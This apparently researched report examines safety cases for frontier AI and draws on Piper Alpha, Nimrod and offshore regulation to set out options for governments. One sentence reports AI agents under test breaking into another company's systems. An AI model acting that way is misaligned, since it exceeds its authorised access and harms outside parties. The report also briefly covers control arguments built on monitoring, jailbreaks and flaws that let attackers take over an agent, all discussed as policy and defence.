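# Government and safety cases for frontier AI: disclosure, research, independent assessment and compliance

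## What is a safety case, and what could a government do with it?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical installations write safety cases, which a regulator must approve before it grants a licence. The method became established after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Since 2024, researchers, companies and governments have been working out whether it can also be used for frontier AI.

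Frontier AI means general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability. Only a handful of organisations, known as frontier developers, train them. These models might help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or they might act in ways their developers can no longer control. A developer that releases one has judged, at least implicitly, that those risks are acceptable. A safety case is a written explanation of that judgement, detailed enough for an outsider to find any weak steps in the reasoning.

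Two 2024 papers did much to bring the idea to AI. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues) sorts the arguments a developer could make, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues) describes what a safety case contains and how governments might use it. The definition is older. The UK Ministry of Defence's safety standard for defence systems calls for a case that is "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" for a stated use in a stated environment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body with no regulatory powers, quoted that standard when it announced its own safety case research in 2024.

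### The four parts

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objective, argument and evidence. They sketch a case for an imaginary model to show how these parts fit together.

| Part | What the developer must supply | In the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The system, its setting, and the conditions under which the argument holds | A trillion-parameter model that anyone with a free account can reach through an online service, with an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to staff |
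| Objective | The requirement that defines "safe enough" | A chance below 10⁻⁷ per year that the model causes an event killing 1,000 or more people |
| Argument | Claims that together imply that the system meets the objective | The model is not capable enough to cause such harm, because it stays below a set of capability "red lines" |
| Evidence | Observable facts that support the claims | Evaluation reports, expert advice on where the red lines belong, a report from outside testers, and a forecast of later gains in capability |

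The objective here is a risk threshold, a level of risk, stated as likelihood and severity, above which the system counts as not safe enough. Nobody could confirm an annual chance of 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) just by watching the model. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, it would take about 30 million years without a disaster (3 divided by 10⁻⁷) to show with 95 per cent confidence that the annual rate is below 10⁻⁷. Running many copies at once does not help much, because copies of one model share its flaws.

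The claim therefore depends on the argument. The sketch uses an inability argument, which holds that the system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. Clymer and colleagues describe how such an argument works. A red team, whose job is to attack or misuse the system, lists the ways a user or the model itself could cause a catastrophe if nothing restrained the model. The team then designs proxy tasks that a model would have to pass to be capable of carrying out the listed plans. The evidence of inability is that the model still fails these tasks after developers train it specifically to pass them.

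That result is useful only if several other claims hold. The extra training must draw out what the model can do, and the model must not become able to do the tasks later, while people are using it. The red team must also be roughly as good at finding dangerous plans as the people it stands in for. Clymer and colleagues say this last claim is hard to justify, because no red team will anticipate everything, such as the software that users may later build around the model.

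A developer can address some of that worry in the scope of the safety case. The scope in the sketch allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, and for further training with more than a tenth of the original computing budget. Once improvements use up that margin, the case lapses and the developer must write another.

Even so, a wide gap remains between the evidence and the objective. An evaluation tests what a model can or will do, and a report of one shows that the model failed certain tasks under certain conditions. None of the evidence listed in the sketch yields a probability, let alone one in ten million, so the developer still has to argue that the red lines are in the right place. Buhl and colleagues offered the sketch as an illustration and did not claim that a case built this way would be sound. They expected early cases to have looser objectives,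 such as staying below a capability threshold.

### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues distinguish four kinds of argument, in the order they expect developers to need them as AI grows more powerful. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with ample computing power. In a control argument, the developer claims that monitoring and other restrictions would stop the system from causing a catastrophe. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the system could do great harm but claims that it reliably behaves as intended. In a deference argument, the developer relies on AI advisors that judge the system safe and are at least as credible as human decision-makers.

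Buhl and colleagues thought in 2024 that developers could already make reasonable inability arguments, but that nobody had well-established methods for supporting other kinds of argument. This is awkward for governments because inability arguments will be the first to fail as models improve. An official body that learns to check capability tests is learning to check only those arguments, and the stakes will be higher by the time developers need the others.

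### How it differs from what developers already publish

A safety framework is a developer's company-wide policy for assessing and reducing severe risks. It typically names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and lists safeguards for models that cross the thresholds. Sixteen companies promised in 2024 to publish one. A safety case concerns a single system. A developer can use it to show that the system meets the framework, but the developer also has to defend the framework itself. Otherwise, a company could run every test its framework calls for and find its model below every threshold, without giving any reason to think that a model below the thresholds is safe enough to release.

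Developers publish a system card with a particular model to describe its tests and safeguards. Buhl and colleagues see an implicit inability argument in many of these cards, which report low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities and leave readers to conclude that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. In a safety case, the developer must state and defend the reasoning that leads from the scores to that conclusion.

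Checklists resemble safety cases even less. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that the developer used the latest testing techniques, or that the design follows a standard, but may learn little about how much risk remains, which is the subject of a safety case's central claim.

### Who writes, who reviews and who decides

The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a decision-maker then approves or refuses a step such as starting a training run or releasing a model. The reviewer can be a separate team inside the company or an outside body. The decision-maker can be the company's board or a regulator, and sometimes a regulator both reviews and decides. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at AISI, describes this as a loop in which the reviewer either passes the case on or sends it back with objections,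 and the decision-maker either approves it or sends it back with objections. The reviewer checks that the objective follows from the claims and that the evidence supports each claim, re-running some of the developer's evaluations if necessary.

The safety case is also useful after the decision. When someone posts a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, the company's incident team can consult the case to see whether it already accounted for the jailbreak and whether the existing safeguards are still enough.

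In a safety case, the developer bears the burden of proof. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. If tests for help with biological weapons gave an ambiguous result, for example, that would count against release, whereas it would favour release if a regulator had to prove danger. One reason to put the burden on developers is that they know more about their models than any regulator does, and know it earlier. An anonymous expert quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a round-up of researchers' opinions, argues that because developers want to deploy systems that may be unsafe, they should have to explain why they think it is safe enough to do so.

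The drawback is that the party with the most to gain from release writes the argument for it. In the same round-up, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, says that writing safety cases would probably harm researchers' thinking, because they would be arguing that a model is safe. Joshua Clymer, first author of the paper on the four kinds of argument, says that trying to imagine a complete case instead helped him notice failures that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in wide use. Both can be right, because someone writing a case to find out whether it holds will learn from gaps that someone trying to get a product released will be tempted to hide. For now, both men would rather see companies publish risk reports, which describe the risks a company has found without having to conclude that the system is safe.

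Much therefore depends on the reviewer. Clymer and colleagues proposed that reviewers weigh the safety case against a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the UK Ministry of Defence has already considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. The York researchers' larger complaint is about timing. In established practice, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until they retire the system. Most work on frontier AI, the researchers argue, starts when a model is ready for release, and treats it as safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it at that point. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout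 its development, and testing it by firing birds at it is one step among many.

Buhl and colleagues did tell developers to start the case while planning a training run and to update it after release, as Feakins and colleagues partly acknowledge. But the criticism still matters for any government that asks for a case only at release. By then the developer has chosen its training data and methods and spent the money. The document can easily become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision the company has already made.

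### What governments could do

Buhl and colleagues made four recommendations to governments. The easiest to follow was to encourage companies to produce and share safety cases. Governments could seek voluntary commitments, sign memorandums of understanding with developers, and set up a secure way to receive safety cases, which will contain trade secrets and sensitive findings. In time, they could also give developers feedback.

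Governments should also fund the research or do it themselves. Templates and worked case studies would make a safety case cheaper for every company to write, and governments could issue official guidance once there was some experience to base it on.

Safety cases also need reviewers. Inside a company, an ethics board has some independence but little time or hands-on knowledge of the models, while the safety team knows the models but is less independent. Outside auditors and model evaluators could have both knowledge and independence, so Buhl and colleagues asked governments to help build an ecosystem of third-party reviewers, with funding or other financial benefits.

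Buhl and colleagues were more cautious about compliance, where they asked governments only to *consider* using safety cases to judge whether developers meet safety requirements. A regulator could require an acceptable case before release, or read the case after an accident to decide whether the developer had been negligent. It could also start by requiring developers to submit their cases, with no power to block anything, while its staff learned how to assess them. Buhl and colleagues thought that frontier AI changes too fast, and is too poorly understood, for specific rules to be enough. They considered safety cases more likely to be appropriate for compliance if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, if the field has established basic best practices, and if the regulator has the capacity and expertise to review the cases. They warned that if governments and developers ignored the open problems,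 safety cases could give unreliable and biased conclusions on which decision-makers then relied too heavily.

These conditions conflict, because rapid progress strengthens the argument for a flexible method but leaves less time for best practice to settle. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) described frontier AI as advancing faster than the ability to manage its risks. Best practice has not yet settled. AISI's researchers have written that nobody can yet produce a full and correct safety case for frontier AI, and in March 2026 Feakins and colleagues found the field still at odds with established methods. On capacity, the committee called AISI an internationally recognised centre for testing and evaluation, but noted that it is not a regulator and depends on voluntary cooperation. The committee also listed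 independent verification of safety claims and proof of safety before release among the gaps in the UK's arrangements.

Governments have since tried all four recommendations in part. AISI has sponsored and carried out research on safety cases. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) describes a California law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and an EU code of practice whose signatories agree to bring in independent external evaluators. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, EU regulators treat adherence to that code as showing that a developer complies with the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.

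## What happened when governments required safety cases in other industries?

Britain formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965, as Feakins and colleagues recount, and later required them in several other dangerous industries. The best evidence of their effects comes from offshore oil and gas, where the government moved from detailed rules to safety cases after a disaster and the regulator studied the results.

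### The Piper Alpha fire

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea, and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, held a 13-month inquiry and concluded that the disaster began with a leak of condensate, a liquid fuel that separates from natural gas (Vielvoye, 1990). One of the platform's two condensate pumps cut out during the night shift. The crew tried to start the other one, which was down for maintenance, without knowing that someone had removed a safety valve from its relief line. The plate covering the gap was not tight, and the leaking condensate exploded.

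Occidental Petroleum, the operator, had a system that should have prevented this. It required a written permit for every job on the platform, so that one team's work would not endanger another's. But crews often ignored the system, and managers assumed it was working because they heard of no problems. The emergency equipment was also unreliable. The crew kept the diesel fire pumps on manual control whenever divers were in the water, and scale had blocked many of the sprinkler heads. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil and gas into the pipelines they shared with Piper Alpha, which fed the fire.

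Government inspectors had visited in June 1987 and June 1988, the second time just weeks before the fire. Cullen called their inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use". Understaffing was partly to blame. The opposition's energy spokesman said there were eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations (Hansard, 1990). But Cullen doubted that more visits of the same kind would have helped. Inspectors checked samples of equipment, and he questioned whether that could ever show how well a company managed safety.

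He had similar doubts about the rules the inspectors were enforcing. *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* (Paterson, 2011) traces them to the sinking of the Sea Gem drilling rig in 1965, which killed 13 people. Parliament responded with a law under which officials would write detailed safety regulations. They produced eleven sets between 1972 and 1980. The rules on keeping wells under control came last, when some of the largest fields were already in production.

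Cullen thought that many of these rules should have set objectives instead of prescribing solutions. They lagged behind the technology, discouraged better ideas and encouraged companies to assume that complying with the rules was enough to be safe. They also dealt poorly with accidents caused by several components interacting, as on Piper Alpha. The Department of Energy both licensed oil production and regulated its safety, which was a conflict of interest, although the energy secretary told Parliament that Cullen had found no evidence that the department put production ahead of safety.

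### What operators had to submit

The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations. It moved offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already regulated large industrial plants on land, and in 1992 it made regulations that required a safety case for every installation in British waters. The operator had to show that:

- its management system was adequate to ensure compliance with safety law
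- it had adequate arrangements for auditing and reporting
- it had identified every hazard that could cause a major accident
- it had evaluated the risks and reduced them to the lowest level that was reasonably practicable.

Under the "reasonably practicable" standard in British law, a company may stop reducing a risk only when the cost of going further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

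The case then needed HSE's acceptance. After 30 November 1995, it was illegal to run an installation without an accepted case. Operators had to revise the case as circumstances changed and resubmit it every three years. They also had to follow the procedures in it and could be prosecuted if they did not.

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes the review process in unusual detail. All 216 cases for existing installations arrived by the deadline. Assessors who had a concern normally discussed it informally and then sent the operator a written "issue note". By the end of March 1995 they had sent 13 notes about problems that the operator had to resolve before acceptance, and 575 about problems that might prevent it. By then HSE had accepted 89 cases.

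Some notes had large effects. The owner of one drilling rig withdrew its case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain after HSE objected that the owner had not shown that the risks to the crew were tolerable. Another company replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform. The major changes ranged in cost from about £10,000 to £8 million.

In a sample of cases, only about 10 per cent of notes led to tangible improvements in engineering or management. Another 45 per cent led the operator to clarify its argument and 45 per cent to send more information, so about nine notes in ten changed the document but not the platform. HSE replied that companies would examine their installations more thoroughly, and propose improvements in the case itself, if they knew an expert would probe it. That is plausible, but HSE accepted that it could not easily measure the effect.

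### Did offshore safety improve?

No disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha has happened in British waters since, but that is weaker evidence than it sounds. *The Cost-Benefit Hurdle for Safety Case Regulation* (Hopkins, 2013) reports a calculation by Robin Pitblado, a risk expert at the consultancy DNV. The British and Norwegian industries had two accidents with large loss of life within eight years in the 1980s: Piper Alpha and the capsize of a Norwegian rig that killed 123 people. That rate would have produced about six in the next 25 years, but there were none.

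Pitblado himself considered the numbers far too small to rely on. If the danger had stayed the same over those 33 years, the chance of both accidents falling in the first eight would be (8/33)², or about 6 per cent. If we also count a Norwegian platform that sank in 1991 with nobody aboard, the chance of at least two of the three falling in the first eight years rises to about 15 per cent. Even these figures overstate the evidence that the regime worked, because the eight-year period begins and ends with a disaster.

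There is more data on injuries than on major accidents, but injury rates don't measure the risk of a major accident. The European Commission estimated that safety cases had halved that risk in Britain, on the grounds that injuries and deaths had fallen by half. Hopkins rejects this inference because injury rates mostly reflect ordinary hazards such as falls, and companies with very low rates have gone on to suffer catastrophes.

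The best available indicator is the number of hydrocarbon releases (unintended escapes of oil or gas), because disasters like Piper Alpha start with one. HSE classes releases as minor, significant or major. The counts below come from HSE's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008*, Envirotech Online's *Threat to water quality from oil and gas leaks falls* (2011) and OEUK's *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026). OEUK is the industry's trade body, and the figures it reports for 2024 and 2025 are unvalidated.

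| Year | Releases | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2001/02 | 113 | Major and significant |
| 2009/10 | 85 | Significant |
| 2010/11 | 73 | Significant |
| 2024 | 27 | Significant (there were no major releases) |
| 2025 | 19 | Significant (there were no major releases) |

The fall is large, though the counts are not strictly comparable because some kinds of release have had no severity class since 2014. The fall was also uneven, and HSE noted a rise in the years before 2008. According to JPT's *Offshore industry has come perilously close*, releases of all kinds fell from 186 in 2010 to 81 in 2014, then rose to 101 in 2016, and HSE's energy director warned that several recent releases had nearly ended in disaster.

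Some of the fall in releases could reflect an ageing industry that produces less. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made*, tested for this with a regression on data from 1995 to 2011. They still found a statistically significant decline after controlling for production, oil prices, water depth, location, and the type and age of each installation. They credit both the operators and the regulator for the decline.

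Their result is better evidence of the decline than of its cause. The safety case regulations covered every installation throughout the period, so there was no group without safety cases for comparison. There is also no good baseline from before the regulations. HSE's *Hydrocarbon releases system* dates the first records to October 1992, because the database was one of Cullen's recommendations. The regulations took effect eight months later, and by then the industry had been changing for four years.

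Those four years are the main difficulty in crediting safety cases. Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations* reports that the operators' association expected its members to have spent £750 million on safety by the end of 1990. The government had also ordered emergency shutdown valves on pipelines, the kind of specific rule that safety cases were supposed to replace. Operators later set up a task force that aimed to halve releases by 2004. In WiredGov's *Offshore Hydrocarbon Releases Down in 2001/2*, the chairman of the industry's safety campaign credits the early progress to companies working together and with HSE.

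HSE tried to separate these influences. For its evaluation, researchers at Aberdeen University interviewed managers at 21 companies. Nine companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, while ten of the other twelve named Cullen's report as the main influence. HSE also examined 13 safety cases that contained enough numbers to compare risk before and after the planned improvements. By the operators' estimates, expected deaths across those installations fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70 per cent, and three old platforms accounted for most of it. But operators made these estimates in documents meant to win acceptance, and HSE attributed the reduction to a combination of causes. The Aberdeen researchers estimated that the safety case regulations had cost £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

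Safety cases probably helped as part of a package that also included a new regulator, heavy spending and some specific rules. Nobody has shown how much of the improvement would have happened without safety cases. Woolfson, a critic of the offshore regime, thought the industry had used the language of "modern goal-setting" to keep its discretion and avoid rules with specific targets.

### The Nimrod safety case

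On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, reviewed the accident for the government and reported in 2009. BAE Systems, which supported the aircraft, wrote the first two phases of the safety case from 2001, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team wrote the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to Haddon-Cave's figures, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

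The safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft missed the fire risk that led to the loss of XV230. A duct carrying very hot air from the engines ran close to places that fuel could reach, and a later modification for refuelling in flight added to the danger. The *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* found that these design flaws had lain dormant for years and that the safety case was the best opportunity to catch them. It called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that proper skill and care would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

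Haddon-Cave blamed a assumption shared by everyone involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. He said writing the safety case became "essentially a paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise" (quoted in Bruxelles2, 2009). A team that assumes an aircraft is safe has no reason to look for an undiscovered fire hazard. The Independent reported that he also blamed ten people by name, five from the ministry, three from BAE Systems and two from QinetiQ, and accused the ministry of sacrificing safety to save money.

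The formal arrangement resembled what many people now propose for frontier AI. An expert developer wrote the argument, an independent company advised on it, and a government body took responsibility for the result, but all three failed. The ministry operated the aircraft, paid for the safety case and wrote part of it, so it was not a detached judge. *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) made 84 recommendations, including an independent airworthiness authority and a new approach to safety cases. The ministry later accepted 80 of them.

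### The debate in the United States

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The presidential commission that investigated the accident recommended something similar to the North Sea's safety cases. The Chemical Safety Board, a federal body that investigates industrial accidents but cannot make rules, took up the idea in its own Macondo investigation. It also planned to discuss safety cases for plants on land in its report on the 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California.

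Supporters had to contend with a 2011 presidential order that told agencies to regulate only where they had reasoned grounds to think the benefits would justify the costs. Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, wrote his paper to help the board deal with this requirement. He argued that nobody can calculate the benefits of a safety case regime, because disasters are too rare to yield reliable statistics and their full costs are unknown. But he pointed out that the order allowed agencies to weigh some benefits qualitatively.

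By his account, the European Commission's attempt at this calculation had an odd result. The Commission cited a British figure of $2.4 million for a human life. At that value, even a large number of deaths would cost little compared with a lost platform or a large oil spill. The Commission's estimate therefore rested almost entirely on property and clean-up costs, although most people would say the regime is meant to save lives.

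Hopkins relied instead on the indicators, and thought it reasonable to conclude from them that risk had fallen somewhat. In Britain, significant and major releases had dropped by at least half. From 2007 to 2009, Norway, which has what is essentially a safety case regime, had fewer losses of well control, fires and collisions than the United States. This comparison is only suggestive, since the two countries differ in many ways besides their safety law.

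Rena Steinzor, an American law professor, argued against bringing the safety case regime to the United States. In Paterson's summary of her argument, BP's long experience of safety cases in Britain may even have contributed to the attitude to risk that it took to the Gulf. But Paterson preferred safety cases, though he also advised against copying Britain wholesale. His main reason was that the industry knows more than its regulator and changes quickly. He argued that a regulator can't write detailed rules for everything the industry does, but can realistically look for the risks that a company is failing to see.

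The United States did not adopt safety cases for offshore oil and gas or for refineries. The federal offshore regulator kept its detailed rules and also required companies to run safety management systems. California responded to the refinery fire with stricter process-safety regulations, which took effect in 2017. The European Union had the same inconclusive evidence but went ahead with an Offshore Safety Directive. The Commission had conceded that its argument for the directive rested on expert opinion, and the chair of a review of the competing cost estimates said none of them was wholly right or wrong.

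### What studies of safety cases have found

Research on other industries does not settle whether safety case regulations reduce the risk of major accidents. In 2006, consultants working for HSE looked for an effect from similar regulations introduced in 1999 for hazardous sites on land. They found no direct evidence that the risk had fallen, but said they would not expect to see a reduction because major accidents are so rare.

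Advocates of safety cases often cite two other studies. In 2012 the Health Foundation, a British charity, reviewed how safety cases are used, with healthcare in mind, and in 2017 Rinehart and colleagues published a NASA-sponsored study. Buhl and colleagues cite the first to support calling safety cases a recognised best practice in the UK, and the second for its finding that practitioners mostly consider them effective. Practitioners' opinions are useful because the people who write and review safety cases see problems that accident statistics don't capture. But practitioners can also miss serious problems, and the Nimrod team would presumably have given a favourable opinion before the aircraft crashed in September 2006.

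Habli is one of the York researchers who defend established safety case methods, but he and his co-authors concluded in Habli et al. (2020) that there is little empirical evidence of what benefits safety cases deliver, and that critics have made plausible objections. They wanted researchers to study how people actually develop safety cases and what problems they run into before testing ways to improve them.

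### Does arguing for safety make people miss danger?

The best-known objection comes from Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT who studies why complex systems fail. In a 2011 paper she argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and trust evidence for what one already believes. An engineer asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence of safety and interpret ambiguous results as favorable. Leveson wanted engineers to look instead for ways the system could be unsafe. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* contains a related complaint, with Nimrod as its example, about a "Paperwork Culture" in which staff spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe.

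In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson replied to Leveson point by point. He argued that she drew too sharp a line between regimes based on safety cases and regimes based on specific rules. Real regimes usually mix the two, and Cullen had said explicitly that both were needed. This is correct, so a government does not have to choose between them. But it does not answer Leveson's point about bias, because an engineer can argue one-sidedly under any set of rules.

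The bias of a safety case's author matters less when someone else has the job of finding fault. The offshore assessors who sent 588 serious issue notes were looking for problems, rather than trying to confirm that the platforms were safe. If engineers begin the case alongside the design, as Feakins and colleagues recommend, it should also come from a search for hazards. The same bias also occurs without safety cases. Occidental worked under detailed rules, and its managers still took silence about problems as proof that there were none.

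These replies show that a good process can limit the bias, but Leveson still has a strong point about poor processes. Haddon-Cave's description of the Nimrod team closely matches what she would predict. An honest but complacent author and a deferential reviewer can produce a long, expensive document that increases everyone's confidence without improving safety.

### What separated useful safety cases from paperwork

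Haddon-Cave (2017) later told the nuclear industry that building a safety case can be tedious or rewarding, depending on attitude. Governments cannot regulate attitude directly, but they can decide who reviews the case and what happens if the reviewer is not satisfied. In the offshore industry, HSE was separate from both the operator and the department that issued licences, and an operator had to shut down if HSE did not accept its safety case. The Nimrod safety case had an adviser rather than a regulator, and the ministry that received the case also wanted to keep the aircraft flying.

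It also matters who writes a safety case. Offshore companies often hired consultants to do the numerical risk assessments, and by 2006 HSE was urging them to keep that work under their own managers' control. Haddon-Cave reached a similar view. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists his principles for safety cases, which he wanted to rename "risk cases". They should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". Length is a hazard because the people who run a system have to be able to use its safety case. When the Aberdeen researchers surveyed 1,102 offshore workers, 72 per cent said the requirement for an accepted case made them more confident that risks were being managed. But nearly a quarter thought safety cases were instructions from HSE to the companies, and more than a fifth thought HSE wrote them.

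Timing was a problem even in the better regime. Operators had to submit a separate case for a new installation at the design stage, when the design is still easy to change. HSE complained that some of the first 13 arrived too late for its comments to affect the project significantly. They were late partly because they were so detailed, and an operator can describe a design fully only after making most of the decisions. A regulator that wants to influence the design has to accept a less detailed case early and a fuller one later. Any government that asked an AI developer for a safety case before a training run would face the same trade-off.

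An accepted safety case did not guarantee that the platform would continue to match it. In a programme that it reported on in 2007, more than a decade after the regime came fully into force, HSE sent inspectors to examine equipment on about 100 installations, all of which needed accepted safety cases to operate. Paterson describes the results as troubling. The main structures were in reasonable condition, but pipes, valves and other equipment were deteriorating, and companies struggled to keep track of which safety equipment was defective or overdue for maintenance. In 2005, the government had replaced the three-yearly resubmission with a thorough review every five years, because resubmission was yielding less each time and companies found it bureaucratic.

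The regulator, HSE, reports in *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) that its inspectors still find serious failings in how operators isolate equipment, which means sealing it off from oil and gas so that people can work on it safely. The Piper Alpha fire began with a failure of this kind.

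## How can a government get developers to share safety cases without a law?

A British offshore operator had to submit a safety case or shut down its platform. Without such a law, a government has to make sharing worthwhile for the developer, by making it less burdensome or by offering something in return. Since 2023, governments have used pledges and testing agreements to get developers to make promises, publish policies and give early access to models. None of the main pledges commits a developer to hand over a safety case.

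### What a developer gains and loses by sharing

Writing a safety case takes time, but a developer may want one anyway. Buhl and colleagues expect safety cases to be most useful, for now, in companies' own decisions about their models. A developer that has written one for that purpose has already done most of the work needed to share it, and the remaining drawbacks come from letting outsiders read it.

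One drawback of sharing is a loss of secrecy. A good safety case describes how the model performed on dangerous tasks, how its safeguards work and where they are weak. Competitors would like to read that, as would anyone trying to get around the safeguards. Giving the document only to a government reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), federal systems that hold sensitive details of many companies' models could become a target for attackers. Companies that take part in government reviews may also face more probing questions about how they built, trained and tested their models.

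A safety case can also become evidence in court. It lists the dangers a company knew about and its reasons for accepting them, which is what a plaintiff's lawyer would look for after an accident. Developers have reason to worry about lawsuits. In 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI now faces a class-action lawsuit over the incident. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its stock market listing. A careful safety case could help a company's defence by showing that it took reasonable care, but the company has to decide whether to share the document before it knows which side it will help.

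Governments have several things to offer developers in return for sharing safety cases. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists some that no private firm can replicate, including classified intelligence, secure computing environments and expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A developer that wants to know whether its model would help someone build a nuclear weapon needs advice from people who understand such weapons, and much of what they know is secret.

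Government testers can also find faults that the developer missed. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under voluntary agreements, found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

A company that shares its safety case can also tell customers that the government has reviewed its model, and it may find it easier to win public contracts. If enough companies cooperate, legislators may see less need for strict rules.

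Developers with weak safety cases have good reason to keep them private, so voluntary sharing will tend to bring in the strongest ones. A government could treat a refusal to share as a warning sign, but only if companies have no legitimate reason to refuse. At present they can cite the risk of exposing trade secrets or being sued. Protecting the documents from leaks and from use in lawsuits would therefore encourage companies to share, and would make a refusal stronger evidence of a weak safety case.

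### What each instrument can change

A government has several instruments, and each one affects a different part of the developer's calculation.

| Instrument | How it changes the incentive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | A company that breaks its promise risks its reputation | Nobody can easily tell whether a company has broken a vague promise |
| Memorandum of understanding | Both sides know in advance what the company will share, when, and who will see it | Either side can usually walk away |
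| Secure channel | Leaks of trade secrets and dangerous details become less likely | A court may still order the company to produce its own copy |
| Expert feedback | The company learns something from each document it shares | The government needs reviewers who know enough to help |
| Procurement terms | A company must share its safety case to win a contract | The terms reach only companies that want to sell to the government |
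| Legal protection | Sharing adds less to the risk of a lawsuit | Protection against other people's lawsuits usually takes legislation |

An agency can most easily provide a secure channel and a promise of feedback, because its existing powers allow both. Legal protection is harder, because even if the agency promises not to publish a safety case or use it for enforcement, an injured person might still obtain it through a court.

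A 2002 US law protects information that companies voluntarily give the government about weaknesses in critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Officials may not release that information under freedom of information law, and nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent, provided the company submitted it in good faith. The law doesn't protect information that people obtain in other ways. A similar law for safety cases could protect the copy that a developer gives the government while leaving victims free to prove the same facts from the company's own records. That would encourage sharing without giving the company immunity, but it would still require a law, even if sharing stayed voluntary.

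Procurement offers more leverage without legislation. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 tells US national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". An agency could ask for a safety case as proof. However, the memorandum also tells agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, and an agency ordered to adopt a product cannot easily refuse it. A safety case for a government system may also reveal little about the risks of the public version, because the two have different users and safeguards.

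### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised security testing before they released their products, partly by independent experts, and public reporting of flaws and risks. According to the Associated Press' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023), the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

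The administration meant the pledges as a stopgap. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* promised an executive order and a push for bipartisan legislation. Biden signed the order that October, and Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Congress has still not passed a general law on frontier AI.

Nine more companies later joined the original seven. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani used a detailed rubric to score how well all 16 had kept the eight commitments, based on what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. They averaged 17 per cent on that commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

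These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. The study shows that two years after the first pledges, outsiders often could not tell whether a company had kept them. It doesn't show that 11 companies left their weights unprotected, because a company that protected its weights well but published nothing about how would get no marks, and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security.

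The next round of pledges, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, was more specific. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

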